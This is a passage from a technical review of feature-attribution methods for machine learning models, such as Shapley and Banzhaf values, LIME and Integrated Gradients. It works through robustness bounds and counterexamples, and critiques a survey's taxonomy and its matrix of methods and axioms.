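With baseline removal, most removal-based methods fit the Taylor formula. The value $v(T)$ equals $f(b)$ plus the effects of all the groups inside $T$. If a method's weights on the values $v(T)$ add up to zero, $f(b)$ cancels and only a weighted sum of effects remains. For example, LIME without a penalty gives scores of $(12,6)$ on the small model $3x_1+2x_1^2x_2$ at $(2,1)$, because it gives each feature three quarters of the interaction effect of 8. The reverse doesn't hold, because Integrated Gradients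 fits the Taylor formula but not the removal formula.

The proof that the Shapley value is unique uses the same decomposition. As Sarpong and Commey recount it, the proof writes any value function as a weighted sum of simple games, each of which has value only when every member of a certain group is present. In each game, the dummy axiom gives nothing to features outside the group, and symmetry and completeness give every member an equal share. Linearity then allows the shares to be added across games. The coefficients of these games are the Harsanyi dividends, so the proof also derives the equal shares in the Taylor framework.

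### Conflicting verdicts on Integrated Gradients

Researchers have judged Integrated Gradients faithful by one definition and unfaithful by another. The linear model $3x_1+2x_2$ at $(2,1)$ illustrates the main judgments. Its output is 8, and the Integrated Gradients scores with a baseline of zero are $(6,2)$.

| What the scores must do | Verdict on Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|
| Add up to the change from the baseline (completeness) | passes, since $6+2=8$ |
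| Share out the Taylor terms fairly | passes all three principles |
| Return the model's own weights (model recovery) | fails, since the weights are $(3,2)$ |
| Show, for any model in a rich class, whether raising a feature raises the output | no better than guessing in the worst case |

The last verdict requires a second model with the same scores, as in the impossibility proof. The function

$$7x_1-8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)+2x_2$$

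also returns 8 at $(2,1)$ and also gets the scores $(6,2)$. But a small increase in $x_1$ raises the output of the linear model and lowers the output of this one.

The verdicts are compatible because the definitions concern different properties of the model. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 6 in both models, which matches the score. The last two definitions concern slopes, and the slope in $x_1$ is 3 in the first model and $-1$ in the second. These two definitions can also disagree with each other, since the repaired version of Integrated Gradients proposed by Han and colleagues returns $(3,2)$ for both models. It therefore passes model recovery but doesn't show that the second model's output falls as $x_1$ increases.

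Integrated Gradients has the same formula as the Aumann–Shapley value, a rule from economics for sharing costs. Sarpong and Commey describe the method as a cost-sharing rule for features. This explains why it does well under definitions based on dividing the output and badly under definitions based on predicting small changes.

### One argument for many methods

A shared formula can make a proof both shorter and more general. Write the scores as $\phi = Av$, where $v$ lists the outputs for all $2^d$ subsets. If a summary rule is complete, its scores add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$ for every $v$. The rows of $A$ therefore add up to a vector with one entry of 1, one of $-1$ and zeros elsewhere, which has length $\sqrt2$. The sum of the $d$ rows can be at most $\sqrt d$ times as long as the spectral norm, so

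$$\|A\|_2\ge\sqrt{2/d}$$

The Shapley value attains this minimum. The argument above covers every complete summary rule of the form $Av$, including rules not yet proposed, while the proof by Lin and colleagues covers only those that also satisfy boundedness.

A shared formula also lets a designer change one part and work out the consequences immediately. For example, a designer could make the Banzhaf value complete by dividing whatever is missing from the total equally among the features. The new rule has a spectral norm of exactly $\sqrt{2/d}$, the same as the Shapley value, so it loses the Banzhaf value's advantage in robustness. It also credits features that the model ignores. For $x_1x_2x_3$ with an ignored fourth feature, a zero baseline and every feature equal to 1, the Banzhaf values add up to $3/4$, so the correction adds $1/16$ to each of the four features, including the ignored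 one.

### How loose the shared constants are

The robustness theorem of Lin and colleagues gives the Banzhaf value, the Shapley value and occlusion the same factor, $2\sqrt d$. The norms they list separately give sharper factors.

The spectral norm of the Banzhaf value is $2^{1-d/2}$. If none of the $2^d$ entries of $v$ changes by more than $c$, then $v$ as a whole moves by at most $2^{d/2}c$, so the scores move by at most

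$$2^{1-d/2}\cdot 2^{d/2}\,c = 2c$$

With 100 features, the factor is 2 instead of 20. When the input changes, the factor can be lowered further, to $\sqrt2$. The change in $v(S)$ depends only on the features in $S$, and each feature belongs to half of the subsets. The squared distance between the two inputs on the features in $S$, averaged over all subsets, is therefore half of the full squared distance.

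Multiplying by the ordinary spectral norm doesn't help the Shapley value. For 100 features it gives a factor of about $1.6\times10^{14}$, because the norm allows for errors in all the subsets of medium size, which are very numerous and get very little weight in the Shapley formula. The remedy is to rescale before taking norms. Choose a positive weight for each subset so that the weights add up to 1. Multiply each $v(S)$ by the square root of its weight, and divide the matching column of $A$ by the same number. The scores stay the same, and the rescaled $v$ moves by at most $c$. If the weights depend only on the size of the subset, the best choice gives the factor

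$$\sqrt{\frac4d+\frac{d}{d-1}\left(\sum_{s=1}^{d-1}\frac{1}{\sqrt{s(d-s)}}\right)^2}$$

This is 2.87 for 100 features and stays below $\pi$ for any number of features. Dividing it by $\sqrt2$ gives the factor for input changes.

| Summary rule, 100 features | Shared theorem | Sharper factor, model changes | Sharper factor, input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 20 | none possible | – |
| Shapley value | 20 | 2.87 | 2.03 |
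| Banzhaf value | 20 | 2 | 1.41 |

For occlusion, the constant of 20 for model changes cannot be lowered. If a new model raises the full prediction by $c$ and lowers every prediction with one feature missing by $c$, each of the 100 scores rises by $2c$. The shared constant therefore does not reflect the difference between occlusion and the other two rules, and it greatly overstates how much Shapley values can change.

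In the earlier example of a compressed model with 11 features, the sharper factor lowers the bound on the change in Shapley values from 0.066 to 0.024. On the small model, it lowers the bound on the ratio of score change to input change from 41 to 20, while the actual ratio was 8.2. Much of the remaining gap comes from using a single Lipschitz constant for the whole region.

### Details that a family theorem misses

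In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) derived LIME's coefficients exactly for linear models. They proved that the coefficients are proportional to the gradient, but also that badly chosen parameters can make LIME miss an important feature.

This can happen even in a model with one feature. LIME's version for tables usually divides each feature's range into boxes at the quartiles, and its linear model uses only whether an altered value is in the same box as the original. For $f(x)=x$ with data spread evenly from 0 to 1, an input of 0.3 lies in the box from 0.25 to 0.5. The coefficient is the average output inside the box minus the average outside it. If all altered values count equally, that is $0.375-0.542=-0.167$, a negative score for a feature that raises the output. Moving the input from 0.49 to 0.51 puts it in the next box and changes the score from $-0.167$ to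 $+0.167$.

The score also depends on the width of the neighbourhood. If an altered value at distance $t$ from the input gets weight $e^{-t^2/(2\sigma^2)}$, the score at 0.3 is $+0.13$ with $\sigma=0.1$ and $-0.01$ with $\sigma=0.3$. At about $\sigma=0.28$ it is zero, so the model's only feature appears to be irrelevant. The local approximation framework has no theorem that identifies which widths are misleading. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg also found misleading artefacts for models that, like decision trees, divide the inputs into regions.

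*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) identified classes of functions on which Integrated Gradients scores are Lipschitz and classes on which they are not. A simple example where they are not is $\min(x_1,x_2)$, which a network can compute as $x_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. With a zero baseline, the scores are $(1,0)$ at $(1,1.01)$ and $(0,1)$ at $(1.01,1)$. All the credit moves from one feature to the other, although the inputs are almost identical and the output is 1 at both. The Shapley value with the same baseline gives $(0.5,0.5)$ both times. The completeness theorem for path methods does not rule out this jump, because both sets of Integrated Gradients scores add up to 1.

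Lundstrom and colleagues also found a gap in the claim that only path methods satisfy the usual axioms. They closed it by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It forbids negative scores for any feature if the output never falls along any path from the baseline to the input on which no feature reverses direction. The small model meets this condition between $(0,0)$ and $(2,1)$, so the axiom rules out the absurd scores $(100,-86)$.

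### Exact averages and sampled ones

Most of the theorems describe exact scores, but software usually approximates them. Lin and colleagues used digit images with 49 patches, which have about 560 trillion subsets, so they estimated the Shapley, Banzhaf, LIME and RISE scores from 10,000 random subsets.

Suppose a program estimates each Banzhaf score by averaging 10,000 randomly chosen contributions between $-1$ and 1. The standard error of a score can be as large as 0.01. With that error in each of 49 patches, two independent runs on the same image typically differ by a distance of about 0.1, whereas the theorem for exact scores gives a difference of zero.

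Using the same random subsets for both inputs solves part of this problem. Each estimated score is still a weighted average of contributions, so it satisfies boundedness, and the shared theorem applies to it exactly, with the factor $2\sqrt d$. The sharper Banzhaf factor may not hold for these estimates, because it relies on weighting all subsets equally. The boundedness argument doesn't automatically extend to the regression that Lin and colleagues used to estimate Shapley and Banzhaf scores, because the regression's coefficients may not be averages of contributions.

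Integrated Gradients has a similar problem, because software replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. With a single step, taken at the input, the method becomes gradient × input, which gives $(22,8)$ on the small model. Ten equal steps, each using the gradient at its end, give $(12.16, 3.08)$, which add up to 15.24. With fifty steps, the scores add up to 14.24. The exact scores add up to 14, which is the change in output. A user can therefore check the approximation by comparing the sum of the scores with that change, although the check could miss errors in individual scores that cancel.

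### A taxonomy built on five choices

Sarpong and Commey organise methods by five choices rather than by one formula, and they trace many disagreements to these choices. Their 2026 survey draws on 105 works, nearly all from before 2025. They argue that researchers should state these choices whenever they report a heatmap or ranking. They also propose a ten-item reporting checklist, with two items on evaluation.

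This is sensible advice, and it helps with a common complaint about baselines. Sarpong and Commey count dependence on a baseline as a failure only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the scores as the only correct ones.

However, the five choices don't fully determine a method. RISE and the Banzhaf value can use the same baseline and keep each feature with probability one half, yet their attributions for the small model are $(10,7)$ and $(10,4)$, respectively. The taxonomy therefore needs the summary rule as a sixth choice.

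Sarpong and Commey also go too far when they conclude that "Disagreement under different choices reflects the choices, not the model." Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value agree on every additive model when they use the same baseline, so their disagreement on the small model proves that the model itself has an interaction effect.

The survey's main product, a matrix of methods and axioms, contains some errors:

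- It marks Integrated Gradients as continuous without conditions, which the example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$ contradicts.
- It denies symmetry to the gradient. But if a function treats two features alike and they have equal values, its two partial derivatives are equal.
- A companion table credits DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with implementation invariance, which the rule lacks.

A reader can use the matrix as a guide to which properties to check, but should look up the proof or a counterexample before relying on an entry.

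### Training examples and model components

Zhang and colleagues support their case for grouping methods beyond input features with shared techniques such as these:

| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Model components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change or remove parts directly | occlusion | leave-one-out | causal tracing |
| Shapley value | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Follow a path | Integrated Gradients | TracIn | attribution path patching |
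| Fit a linear model | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

Leave-one-out retrains the model without one example, and causal tracing disturbs or restores the activity of internal components. COAR is the component-level counterpart of Datamodels.

The proposal is most convincing where a proof carries over as well as a technique. TracIn, which scores training examples, multiplies the gradient of the loss on a training example by the gradient of the loss on a test example at each training step, and adds up the products. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss on training example $j$ and $\ell$ the loss on the test example. If training moves the weights $\theta$ continuously in the direction $-\sum_j\nabla\ell_j$, the chain rule gives

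$$\ell(\theta_{\text{start}})-\ell(\theta_{\text{end}}) = \sum_j\int\nabla\ell\cdot\nabla\ell_j\,dt$$

The scores therefore add up to the total fall in the test loss. The proof is the same as the completeness proof for path methods, with a path through the model's weights instead of its inputs. Real training takes finite steps, so the equality is only approximate.

The results on summary rules also carry over because they hold for any list of values $v(S)$. For example, Wang and Jia first proved their result about the Banzhaf value for training data.

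For components, even the bound for changed inputs still holds in some cases. One is a network of ordinary layers with ReLUs, where removing a unit means setting its output to zero. Removing units this way never raises the product of the layers' spectral norms, which limits how fast the output can change. If the input moves by a small distance, the Shapley values of all the units, taken together, change by less than $\pi$ times that product times the distance.

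Removal is harder for training examples because each $v(S)$ comes from a separately trained model. A robustness bound would need a Lipschitz constant that covers every retrained model, and random seeds add noise to each value. Interactions cause the same problem as before. If two training examples are identical, leaving out one may barely change the model, so both can score near zero even if the model needs one of them.

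Methods that share a technique don't necessarily share a theorem. Zhang and colleagues put Integrated Hessians and influence functions in one row because both use second derivatives. But Integrated Hessians measures interactions between features, while influence functions estimate, without retraining, the effect of leaving out a training example. Grouping them this way doesn't provide a common formula that would let one proof cover both.
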